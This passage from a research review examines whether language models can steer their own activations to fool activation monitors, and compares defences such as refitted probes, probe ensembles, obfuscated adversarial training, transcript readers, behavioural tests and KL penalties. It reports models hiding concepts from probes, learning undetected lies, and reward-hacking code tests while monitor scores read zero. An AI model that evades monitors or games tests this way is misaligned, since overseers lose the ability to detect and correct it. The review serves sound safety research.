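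Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes a framework for deciding when developers can train on written reasoning without making it much harder to read. The company also thinks it is important to prepare for losing written reasoning as a source of evidence. If that happens, developers will depend more on activation monitors and will have a stronger reason to keep some of them out of training.

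## How far models can control their activations without special training

Fine-tuning can teach a model to evade monitors, but evasion would be a more immediate problem if models without this training could already change their activations on request. Researchers have looked for this ability in two ways. Some name a concept and ask a model to strengthen or weaken its internal representation of that concept while doing another task. Others use a method from neuroscience, in which they show a model a score computed from its activations and ask it to change the score.

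### Neurofeedback in people

A neurofeedback system measures a person's brain activity and displays it to them as it changes. *Experiencing your brain* describes a typical set-up in which a screen shows the strength of one brain rhythm as a bar, and the person tries to move the bar to a target level. People have learned to control brain rhythms and the activity of chosen brain areas this way. Monkeys learned to control single neurons as early as 1969, and *Closed-loop fMRI at the mesoscopic scale of columns and layers* reports that later studies found similar control in humans.

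People can learn to control a signal from their own brain without knowing what it means. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a person looks at a face and tries to make a circle on a screen as large as possible. A classifier sets the circle's size by predicting from brain activity how much the person likes the face, but the researchers don't explain this. People learn to enlarge the circle through trial and error, and they may later find the face more attractive. The classifier does the same job as a probe. In the polygraph and brain-scan experiments, by contrast, researchers told the volunteers how to alter their responses.

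Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, point out that neurofeedback in people and animals usually takes hours or days, during which the connections between neurons change. That is closer to training a model than to prompting one. This limits the comparison with the experiments below, in which the weights stay fixed, so a model can learn only from the text of the conversation.

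### Control or pattern matching?

Ji-An and colleagues showed models up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1. The label depended on the model's own activation for that sentence, and specifically on whether it was high or low along a chosen direction. One such direction was that of a linear probe for morality. The researchers then asked the model to imitate one of the labels and measured

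d = (mean score when imitating 1 − mean score when imitating 0) / standard deviation

When the models wrote their own sentences, their activations moved in the requested direction. Llama-3.1-70B's activations sometimes moved beyond the range that ordinary sentences produce. When Ji-An and colleagues replaced the model's reply with a randomly chosen sentence, the effect was much smaller and nearly vanished in the early layers. Control was also weaker along directions that account for little of the variation in activations, so the researchers conclude that models can control only a small part of what they compute.

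Aoki and colleagues object that the examples may reveal what the labels mean. If most sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts, a model can write about another kind act, and so could a person who had seen only the text. Replacing the reply does not fully remove this problem, because the activations may still reflect the sentence about a kind act that the model was about to write. Lindsey (2026) raises a similar doubt in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

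It is also unclear whether models can read their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues found that models could learn to predict the label of a new sentence, but this might also be pattern matching. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) changed a model's internal state directly and found that its reports changed too. This is preliminary evidence that models can read some of their own states, but they may still be unable to change the states they can report.

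To test control without the examples, Aoki and colleagues had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and showed them a score after each turn. A probe estimated the probability p that the sentence was, for instance, positive in tone, and the score was either 100p or 100 − 100p, rounded to a whole number. The models were told to maximise the score but not how it was calculated. If they could control their activations, p should have ended higher when the score was 100p than when it was 100 − 100p.

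Aoki and colleagues tested four models with probes for sentiment, morality and truth at five layers. They also asked each model to classify the sentence itself, which gave 120 comparisons in all. Forty-five showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, but every effect was smaller than half a standard deviation. More than half of the 45 involved sentiment, and 19 came from a single model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers conclude that the models did not show reliable control.

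Models may still have some control. If there were no real effects, only about six of the 120 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level, even before the researchers' correction for the number of tests. However, the sentiment results could have a simpler cause. At the middle layer, p rose during the conversation under both rules, so models were shown improving scores under the first rule and worsening scores under the second. This good or bad news might be enough to make a model's activations more positive or negative.

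### The Activation Controllability Benchmark

Kowalski and colleagues dropped the feedback and named the target. In their Activation Controllability Benchmark, published in August 2026, a model copies a neutral sentence word for word while following an instruction about an unrelated concept, such as bread. To find the concept's direction, c, the researchers take the model's activation at the end of a request for information about bread and subtract the average activation for 99 unrelated words. They then measure how far the activation at each copied token, r, extends in that direction:

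projection = r·c / |c|

The benchmark tests 25 open models, ranging from 4 to 744 billion parameters, on 50 sentences and ten concepts. One of its six measures, Dial Rank, is a correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering. The other five are expressed in standard deviations of the model's normal variation.

| Measure | Meaning of a high value | Lowest of 25 models | Highest of 25 models | Llama 3.1 8B |
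|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | The concept gets stronger on request | 0.74 | 16.06 | 13.96 |
| Suppress | The concept falls below its normal level on request | −0.35 | 1.45 | 0.43 |
| Dial Rank | Four requested strengths come out in the right order | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Temporal Control | The concept appears in the requested part of the sentence | −0.22 | 6.77 | 4.82 |
| Coverage | The concept is present even in the type of word where it is weakest | −0.54 | 4.03 | 3.42 |
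| Layer Targeting | The concept is concentrated at the requested layer | −0.035 | 0.054 | 0.027 |

To combine the measures, Kowalski and colleagues convert each to a value q, which is 0.5 for no control and 1 for full control. The overall score is

S = 2 × (q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅ × q₆)^(1/6) − 1

The scores ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B. The top score is close to the most that current models could achieve. No model could target a concept to a single layer, and few could suppress one much below its normal level, so these two values of q stay near 0.5. A model with perfect results on the other four measures would score only 2 × 0.25^(1/6) − 1, or about 0.59. The scores also depend partly on which models were tested, because the researchers set full control on three of the measures just above the best result in their sample.

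Control did not increase with size. The largest model, GLM 5.2, has about 90 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but scored about half as high, at 0.271. Newer models in most families also scored lower than their predecessors. Ji-An and colleagues had found stronger control in larger models, but they compared older models on a different task.

The choice of layer may account for some of that decline. The researchers measured Coverage and Temporal Control 90% of the way through each network. In a similar copying task, Lindsey found that older Claude models kept the concept active until the last layer, while in the newer Opus 4.1 it faded to its normal level by then. A model like Opus 4.1 could therefore have good control in its middle layers and still score poorly on both measures. But the choice of layer cannot explain the low scores of the two GPT-OSS models, because they were also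 weakest on Engage, which uses each model's best layer.

Models also get better at controlling their activations during ordinary training, even though nobody trains them to do it. The developers of two Olmo models publish copies from different stages of training. The models' overall scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.38 before they learned to act as assistants, and to 0.40 and 0.42 in the finished versions. Some of the increase probably comes from following instructions better, and the researchers give no margins of error for these scores.

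Models can retain some of this control on harder tasks. Kowalski and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to factor polynomials while keeping a concept active. As the problems got harder, its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, but the concept remained detectable at all but perhaps the hardest level. Keeping the concept active did not reduce the number of correct answers. Bailey and colleagues, by contrast, found that evasion made a model worse at writing database queries. The results may differ because a concept like bread plays no part in factoring polynomials.

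Engage probably overstates control, because it compares a prompt that names the concept with one that does not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that just mentioning a concept to Claude models could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. Dial Rank and Temporal Control are better evidence, because they compare prompts that all name the concept. Most of the 25 models did well on these measures.

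In the copying task, models could often use this control to hide a concept from linear probes, activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists words an activation makes the model more likely to use later. But the concepts were harmless, and nobody had designed the monitors to withstand such changes in activations. The models were also following an explicit request, which anyone reading the conversation would notice.

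### A second model as the writer

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) returned to feedback in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* to try to settle the dispute between Ji-An and Aoki. In their first experiment, published in October 2026, a model wrote a new sentence on each of 20 turns and tried to raise or lower a score computed from its activations. The researchers used 42 different scores. A few came from probes for concepts such as sentiment, but most measured properties that are hard to guess from the text, such as how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. The researchers scaled each score so that ordinary sentences have a median of 50 and nearly all fall within a range of 100 points.

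By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its scores by an average of 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. Three other models moved theirs by less than one point. This result alone could mean either that the two successful models used their activations or that they learned from the scores which sentences worked.

To separate these explanations, the researchers let each of the five models write sentences for each of the others. The writer saw the scores, but they came from the other model's activations as it processed the sentences. A writer in this position has no access to the activations it is trying to change and can succeed only by choosing suitable sentences. The researchers described the results for these pairs with the formula

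expected effect = average + writer's skill + how easily the other model's scores move

Suppose the average shift is 5 points, a writer's skill adds 8, and the ease of moving its own scores adds 2. If access to its own activations gives the writer no advantage, the formula predicts that it will move its own scores by 15 points. A shift of 22 points would suggest that access added 7. In the experiment, no model did significantly better than its prediction. Gemma and Qwen were skilled writers, but they moved other models' scores about as well as their own.

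This supports Aoki and colleagues' objection, but it leaves another possibility. A model might alter its activations while it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore fixed the sentence for 30 turns and tested ten models. For comparison, they ran the same sessions with random scores in place of real ones and calculated

control = (real − random, when asked to raise) − (real − random, when asked to lower)

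where "real" and "random" are the model's actual scores in sessions that displayed real or random numbers. Any change that occurs under both requests, such as drift as the conversation gets longer, cancels out.

Three of the ten models showed some control. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest difference, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The other seven were all within 0.2 points of zero. In the two Qwen models, the effect appeared within the first few turns and persisted. These effects are too consistent to dismiss, but they are about a tenth as large as those in the first experiment, so most of the apparent control there came from the choice of sentences.

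Baldelli and colleagues then repeated the fixed-sentence test on eight models with six monitors, one each for truthfulness, deceptiveness, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. The monitors' AUROCs ranged from 0.71 for deceptiveness to 0.97. Averaged over the monitors, no model learned to lower the score, and only Qwen3.5-27B showed control in the requested direction. Its effect was about one point and came from raising the score.

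The result is less certain for models that reason in writing before each reply. No effect lasted through the session, but the margins of error were several points wide, so we can't rule out a small one. The monitors' scores for the same repeated sentence also drifted by tens of points in these conversations, whether the feedback was real or random. This drift was far larger than any change a model produced by trying.

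### Why the results differ

Kowalski and colleagues found that models could often hide a concept, but Baldelli and colleagues found that none learned to lower a monitor's score. The two tasks differ in how much signal the text itself produces. A sentence about a crowded bus has nothing to do with bread, so a model hides the concept of bread completely if it keeps the signal at the level it would have if nobody had mentioned bread. A false statement itself produces a signal that a truthfulness monitor can detect, so the model has to push the signal below that level to lower the score.

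The models Kowalski and colleagues tested did poorly on the equivalent task. On Suppress, which measures how far a concept falls below its normal level, 24 of the 25 models scored between −0.35 and 0.56. Both sets of results would fit if models can leave out a concept they do not need but cannot easily remove one that comes from the text they are processing. Baldelli and colleagues also consider the findings consistent. Claude models may be worse at leaving concepts out, since according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a concept Claude was told to avoid was still much more active than one nobody had mentioned.

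No one has tested this explanation directly, and the experiments differ in other ways. They have six models in common, so the choice of models is a less important difference.

| Model | Overall score on the benchmark | Control with a fixed sentence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.456 | within 0.2 of zero |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.402 | within 0.2 of zero |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.249 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.175 | within 0.2 of zero |
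| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.136 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.072 | within 0.2 of zero |

The two models with the best benchmark scores showed no control in the other experiment, and the model that showed the most control there ranked second to last on the benchmark. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but the two tests may well measure different abilities.

One reason could be the type of feedback, since a model may find it easier to act on the word "bread" than to work out from a series of numbers what to change. Gurnee and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They found that Claude models can adjust a small set of internal patterns linked to words, and Anthropic reports that Claude has trouble adjusting others. Most of Baldelli and colleagues' 42 scores do not correspond to any word. But the researchers told the models how the score worked in half of their sessions, and this rarely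 helped. For the monitors, the explanation named an ordinary concept such as deception and sometimes made the results worse, so the lack of a name can't be the whole reason.

The measures also make the gap look larger than it is. If scores for ordinary sentences follow a normal distribution, one standard deviation on Baldelli and colleagues' scale is about 21 points, so their largest effect with a fixed sentence is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Kowalski and colleagues report Engage values of up to 16 standard deviations, but they divide by the variation among sentences unrelated to the concept. Those sentences probably vary little, so even a modest change in the activation can amount to many standard deviations.

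Control also varies with depth. In 19 of the 25 benchmark models, Engage was highest between 85% and 100% of the way through the network. Baldelli and colleagues computed most of their 42 scores at 33% or 66% and found control mostly at 66%, so they may have missed the layers where it is strongest. Their monitors could read layers up to 85% of the way through, but the researchers chose each layer for the monitor's accuracy.

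An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying whether a sentence has the monitored property and whether the researchers name that property or show only a score. They would use the same models, monitors and layers throughout, and compare each result with the monitor's score for the same sentence when the model wasn't asked to change anything. If models could keep a signal low only when the sentence lacked the property, whether or not the researchers named it, the signal's starting level would explain the disagreement. If naming the property also let models lower the score for false or deceptive sentences, the feedback would be the main reason, and monitors would be more vulnerable than Baldelli and colleagues' results suggest.

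The researchers should also count how many sentences fall below an alarm threshold set in advance, because a one-point shift matters only for a sentence already close to the threshold. Most importantly, they should add lies that the model composes itself and has to keep consistent over several questions. Baldelli and colleagues supplied every deceptive sentence in their tests, so the model never had to keep track of what it was hiding. If the model needs the monitored signal to maintain a lie, lowering the score should make its answers less consistent.

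## Which defences hold against pressure they were not built for

Developers usually choose a defence to counter one kind of pressure. For example, refitting a probe corrects for changes in a model's activations, and a KL penalty discourages changes in what the model writes. Either can fail under another kind of pressure. Few experiments test one defence against several kinds, so the comparisons below combine results from different models and tasks and are only approximate.

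### Keeping a monitor out of training

A developer can train a model by other means, run the monitor once at the end and discard the model if it fails. MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, uses an example to show how this differs from training on the monitor's score. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce a safe one, and that a test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If the developer saves the test for the end, the chance that a model that passes is safe is

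(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and an unsafe model needs only a small change to do so, almost every model passes and the chance stays near 10%.

Only 18% of models pass the final test, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average to find one that passes, and discard the rest. A weaker test helps much less. If 1% of models are safe and safe models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is safe to 2%. Adding a second test as good as the one in the example, with unrelated errors, would raise that example's chance from 50% to 90%, but only 9% of models would pass both. One commenter objected that a developer's ideas probably succeed or fail together. If nearly all the ideas work, or none do, discarding models changes little.

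*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training already includes many imperfect measures of good behaviour. Which ones developers leave out affects how well they can measure safety and how much retraining they need. Suppose that training on one check raises the share of safe models from 10% to 30%, but that unsafe models then pass the remaining test 30% of the time instead of 10%. A model that passes now has a 56% chance of being safe, and the developer needs about two attempts to get a passing model instead of five or six. Holding a check back is therefore worthwhile only if training on it would weaken the remaining tests more than it improved the model.

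*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively recommends using some checks in training and reserving others for evaluation. Its author thinks current models behave fairly well, partly because developers train them on ratings of their answers, which are also an imperfect measure, but accepts that such training also favours any misbehaviour the ratings miss.

Experiments on held-out probes give mixed results. The probes that Wehner and Fritz held out of training still worked afterwards, but their model was under no particular pressure to evade them. In *Neural Chameleons* (2025), fine-tuning reduced the share of bad cases caught by probes that were not used in training. A held-out probe gives little independent evidence if it relies on much the same signal as the training probes, so a behavioural test is a safer final check.

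Similarly, a forger who cannot practise on a particular scanner cannot learn its weaknesses from it, but a fake that works on a similar scanner may still get through. A biometric check can also lose its value even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Deepfake software came to reproduce the performer's heartbeat, a signal used to detect fakes, because its developers wanted more realistic skin.

### Refitting the probe

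Refitted probes recovered most of the accuracy lost to ordinary updates, and they also worked on models that had evaded a frozen probe in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments. In both cases, the labelled examples were run through the changed model, so their activations reflected the change. Refitting helps much less when a model hides a state only under conditions missing from the examples. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026), refitting on ordinary examples raised the share of hidden cases caught from 4% to 15%, while refitting on examples of the hidden state raised it to 99%.

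The 99% is hard to achieve in practice, because a developer with reliably labelled examples of hiding would have found them by some other means and would have less need for the probe. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, because the refitted probes were as accurate as the originals on ordinary replies. Suppose that 5% of a model's bad replies occur under the hiding conditions, and that a probe catches 15% of those and 95% of the rest. It would catch 91% overall, but would score 95% on a test set that lacked the hiding conditions.

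Developers can also refit a probe repeatedly while they train on its score. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, worries that this pushes a model towards activations that no probe can read. A commenter replied that if one round of training moves the signal only to where a new linear probe can find it, the next round should carry the same small risk as before. Both can be right, because small risks add up. If each round had a 2% chance of making the signal unreadable, the chance over 50 rounds would be

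1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, up to 50 rounds lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 on replies like those used to fit the probes. This suggests that the risk per round is much lower, at least for short runs on models of that size.

Biometric detectors depend on their training examples in the same way. Training on ten kinds of photograph prepared one network for an eleventh, but jiiov's wide range of training data did not prepare it for the ScreenSpoof fakes. Gaps in the training data may be easier to fill in biometrics, though. A laboratory that hears of a new material can buy some and make fakes from it, whereas a developer may not know which conditions lead a model to hide a state.

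### Using several probes, or probes of a different design

A set of probes can cover more of the ways in which a state appears in the activations. With K probes, whose scores for an activation are z₁ to z_K, the monitor raises an alarm if any score is above zero:

max(z₁, z₂, …, z_K) > 0

The Zurich and Tübingen experiments compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 non-linear probes, which counts an activation as harmless only if it is on the harmless side of every probe's boundary. When the probes were frozen, the set failed much as the single probe did. When the researchers kept updating the probes, the set reduced harmful replies to new requests more than the single probe did. The two had been about equally accurate on the original models, so a probe's initial accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work as a training signal.

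In Wehner and Fritz's DPO runs, held-out probes stayed more accurate when training used ten probes instead of one. This advantage disappeared when the probes' readings entered the loss directly. Ten probes also take ten times as much compute as one. Wehner and Fritz conclude that using a set of probes adds little when developers can refit a probe after training.

How a probe combines its scores for individual tokens can affect how well it withstands this pressure. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that after reinforcement learning against the monitor, probes that averaged token scores over a reply caught only 18% to 41% of harmful replies at a 1% false-positive rate, while attention probes still caught at least 98%. Probes that used the highest token score also held up.

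Averaging probably fails because many low scores can outweigh a few high ones, as they did in long inputs to Gemini. However, using only the highest score can cause many false alarms on such inputs. Attention probes were among those that lost accuracy in *Neural Chameleons* after a different kind of training, so resistance to one kind of training doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

The frozen set failed, as the biometric results would lead one to expect. Combining detectors may help little if they all use the same photograph, and probes that read the same activations have a similar limitation, since one change can cause errors in all of them. The biometric results gave no reason to expect attention probes to outperform averaging.

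### Training the model to keep harmful states readable

Bailey and colleagues proposed obfuscated adversarial training, which changes the model instead of the monitor. Developers train a probe and freeze it. They then repeatedly search for cases in which the model behaves harmfully without triggering the probe, and update the model's weights so that the probe detects those cases too. The aim is to make attacks harder, and Bailey and colleagues found that attackers did need more effort to get past the probe.

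In September 2026, a researcher examined two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, after training of this kind. Each had six frozen probes, with thresholds set on 500 harmless examples. Under the strongest attack tested, the probes detected none of 60 harmful cases on either model, and the harmfulness of the replies averaged about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the cases were independent, zero detections in 60 would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 5%.

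The training had achieved its immediate aim of adding weights that push activations along the probe's direction, towards an alarm. The main direction of this push had a cosine of 0.59 to 0.66 with the probe's direction in the smaller model and 0.76 to 0.78 in the larger one, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. But the push was too weak. In the smaller model, it grew from 0.012 to 0.019 as the attack became stronger, while the total shift away from an alarm grew from 0.10 to 0.31. In the larger model, the strongest attack also reduced the added weights' normal contribution by about two thirds, from 0.062 to 0.021.

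This attack had full access to the model and the probes, which an ordinary user does not have. The researcher studied one trained model of each size and had no matching model without the training, so the experiment can't show how much harder the defence made an attack. The models' weights were also fixed during the experiment, and later fine-tuning might weaken the added push. The defence might also cause false alarms, because the smaller model's added weights responded in the same way when the researcher manipulated harmless prompts.

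Biometrics has no close counterpart, since nobody can redesign living skin to make it easier to tell from silicone. Challenge-response tests come nearest, because they draw a stronger signal from genuine users than those users would give by sitting still. They share the weakness that an adversary may also respond to the challenge.

### Using a separate model to read the transcript

A fixed model can read the conversation transcript instead of the monitored model's activations. This removes one form of pressure, because further training of the monitored model cannot change how the fixed model works. An operator needs to know how much information is lost by not reading the activations.

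Oldfield, Im and colleagues measured part of this loss in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (October 2026). They gave four open models stories from online forums and asked whether the writer was in the wrong, with and without a hint from the user about the answer. The monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Each monitor was a set of LoRA weights that became active only after the conversation had ended, so it could read everything the model had stored about the conversation without affecting the answer.

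The researchers trained one monitor on the model's original computations and others on those it produced when it read an altered version of the transcript. The table gives AUROCs for these monitors and for a simple score based on how much more probable the model's answer was than the alternative.

| What the monitor reads | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
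| Original computations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same text, with an extra instruction at the start | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text, packed into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Difference in the answers' probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The monitor with the original computations had the highest average for every model, both here and in a test with an agent that reviewed software changes. It led the strongest altered version by at most 0.014. The lead was often larger on stories where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had an effect. On these stories, the score based on the answers' probabilities did much worse, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the others.

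An operator who switched to a separate reader would probably lose more than 0.014. In each of these comparisons, the model that gave the answer also processed the altered transcript, so the monitor could still use what that model had learned. A different model, or a copy from before training, would lack some of this knowledge. Oldfield and colleagues did not pressure the models to evade the monitors, so their result does not show which kind would better withstand that pressure.

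The clearest examples of what a separate reader may miss come from the models with hidden goals that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested. They call a falsehood "contextual" if the transcript is enough to establish it, and "introspective" if an observer also needs to know what the model believes. In one test, two models each denied having a particular goal, but only one of them was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the true denials. Neither a copy of the lying model from before it acquired the goal nor any other reader of the text could tell them apart.

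Pressure can also change the text. The models that Cundy and Gleave trained learned to tell lies that a fixed copy failed to detect, and the model in Google's accidental run mentioned fewer of its shortcuts. The other drawback is that running a second model takes computing power.

This defence resembles a guard who watches people use a biometric scanner. The guard can notice a mask that the scanner accepts but cannot see under the skin, much as a separate reader misses a lie that leaves no trace in the text. Extra biometric sensors record physical properties that a camera cannot, whereas a model's activations depend on text that the separate reader also sees, so the comparison would suggest a larger loss than Oldfield and colleagues found.

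### Combining activation, text and behavioural checks

Gao compared monitors that read activations, text or both on four tasks. Each monitor had a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%. For the predictions about refusals and agents, the text monitors also had forecasts from a larger language model. The table shows the share of bad cases caught.

| What the monitor predicts | Text | Activations | Both |
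|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will obey hidden instructions | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | no valid threshold | no valid threshold | no valid threshold |

Adding activations to text helped on two of the four tasks, but the combination beat activations alone only for high-stakes requests. In the web-agent test, the monitors ranked cases well (AUROC 0.85 to 0.87), but Gao had only 23 of the 59 independent harmless cases needed to set a threshold. Reading activations added at most 0.067% to the model's running time in Gao's measurements, not counting the probe itself, so it is worth trying in most systems. Gao did not test any of the combinations against an adversary.

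How an operator combines two monitors determines what happens when one fails. Suppose a probe catches 90% of bad cases and a text monitor catches 80%, each has a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are unrelated.

| Rule for an alarm | Bad cases caught | Caught if the probe falls to 10% | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor is enough | 98% | 82% | 1.99% |
| Both monitors must agree | 72% | 8% | 0.01% |

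A cascade in which the text monitor sees only what the probe has flagged follows the second rule. It keeps false alarms and costs low, but it misses whatever the probe misses. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes matched medium-sized language models on unfamiliar data, and recommends them as an inexpensive first stage. It also warns that developers must choose in advance which concepts to look for. The Gemini cascade is less strict because a very high probe score alone raises an alarm, but inputs with low probe scores still pass unread. An operator could detect a failing probe by also sending the text monitor a random sample of the conversations the probe passed. If the probe missed 10,000 bad conversations, a 1% sample would contain about 100 of them, and the text monitor in the example would catch about 80.

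Behavioural tests are needed because a low monitor score can mean very different things. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write short programs. The reward depended on a test the model could see, so the model could cheat by writing code that passed only that test. Zhou and Tao used hidden tests to measure how often it did so.

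The model was trained against three monitors, which had detected cheating moderately well before this training, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.78. One was an activation probe. The other two estimated how early in its written reasoning the model had settled on its answer, because cheating needs little thought. They cut the reasoning short, had the model answer from there, and checked whether that answer matched its final one. One did this at five points in the reasoning and the other at a single point.

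| Monitor used in training | Typical score after training | Programs that cheated, by run |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 98% |
| Activation probe | almost zero | 95%, 96%, 97% |
| Early commitment, five points | zero | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Early commitment, one point | zero | 9%, 13%, 93% |

The two commitment monitors gave a typical score of zero in all six runs, whether the model cheated in 9% of its programs or 94%. With the single-point monitor, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average score. Only the hidden tests distinguished the runs. The results come from one model and three runs per monitor, but each monitor's runs differed only in their random seed, so a difference in set-up can't explain the spread.

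The probe's score was close to zero from the start of training for a simpler reason. Zhou and Tao had tested the probe at the end of the program, but during training they read it after an added question about honesty. They would have discovered the problem before training if they had run a few known examples of cheating through the training system.

Shire and Kim found that labelled harmful prompts can also expose deliberate tampering. In three of five trials, someone who controlled a model update could weaken a probe for one category of harm without triggering either routine check. A test on labelled harmful prompts from every category caught all three cases. However, Shire and Kim added this test after seeing the results, and it needs labelled prompts for each category an operator cares about.

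The biometric evidence supports combining checks that rely on different kinds of information, since face recognition systems accepted far fewer fakes once attack detectors were added. Hidden tests have no good biometric equivalent, because they measure whether a program works, and a scanner at a door can't measure what a person will do after getting in.

### Limiting the training itself

Developers can also restrict how far training moves the model. If training reaches the best possible balance between the reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the relative probability of two answers becomes

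new ratio = old ratio × exp((R₁ − R₂) / β)

where R₁ and R₂ are their rewards. Suppose that undetected lies earn 2 and honest answers earn 1, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, and that the reference model tells one undetected lie for every 1,000 honest answers. With β = 1, such lies would make up 0.3% of these answers after training. With β = 0.2 they would make up 13%, and with β = 0.1 they would make up 96%.

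The values of β in the example differ from those in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, partly because GRPO rescales the rewards. But the formula helps explain why their models changed from honest to mostly dishonest over a narrow range of KL penalties. Zhou and Tao used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001) and cite earlier experiments with similar programming tasks in which honest behaviour appeared only when both the KL penalty and the detector's penalty were strong enough. However, a strong KL penalty holds back useful changes as much as harmful ones.

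A KL penalty protects much less when training acts on the model's own activations, because it limits only changes in the model's outputs. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers used one with both frozen and updated probes, and the frozen probes still failed. Their penalty covered only ordinary requests, so it did not limit how the models represented harmful requests. They did not report a comparison without the penalty, so it is unknown exactly how much it contributed.

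Another possible limit is to use a probe's score only as a reward, so that training does not use information about how each activation affects the score. Nanda finds this less worrying than putting the score in the loss. A commenter expected it to be worse, thinking that a model trained this way would learn to evade more kinds of probe. Gupta and Jenner's results partly support the commenter. Their training used only rewards, and evasion of the weaker probes carried over to similar ones that the model had not encountered.

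A phone that locks after several failed attempts similarly limits a forger's search. The comparison fits when a fixed copy grades the answers, because the model must then search for wording that the copy misjudges, but not when training uses the model's own activations, because the penalty then leaves most of the search unrestricted.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Where it helped | Where it failed or may fail | Main cost |
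|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor kept out of training | Training on other probes, with little reason to evade (Wehner and Fritz) | Fine-tuning that affected unfamiliar probes (*Neural Chameleons*) | Discarding models that fail |
| Refitted probe | Ordinary updates; training against a frozen probe | Hiding under conditions missing from the examples | New labelled examples |
| Several or non-linear probes | Training with constantly updated probes | Training with frozen probes | More probes to fit and run |
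| Probes that use attention or keep the highest score | Reinforcement learning against the monitor (Gupta and Jenner) | Other fine-tuning, at least for attention probes (*Neural Chameleons*) | False alarms on long texts with some designs |
| Obfuscated adversarial training | Made attacks more expensive (Bailey and colleagues) | Strong attacks with full access to the model | Extra training; possible false alarms |
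| Separate reader | Changes to the monitored model's activations | Lies that depend on what the model believes; text shaped by training | Running a second model |
| Activation and text monitors together | Two of four tasks, without an adversary (Gao) | Cascades in which the probe fails | More false alarms if either monitor can raise one |
| Behavioural tests | Cheating that three monitors failed to show (Zhou and Tao) | Behaviour that the tests do not cover | Building hidden tests |
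| KL penalty | Grading by a fixed copy, with a strong penalty (Cundy and Gleave) | Training on the model's own activations | Slower learning of useful changes |
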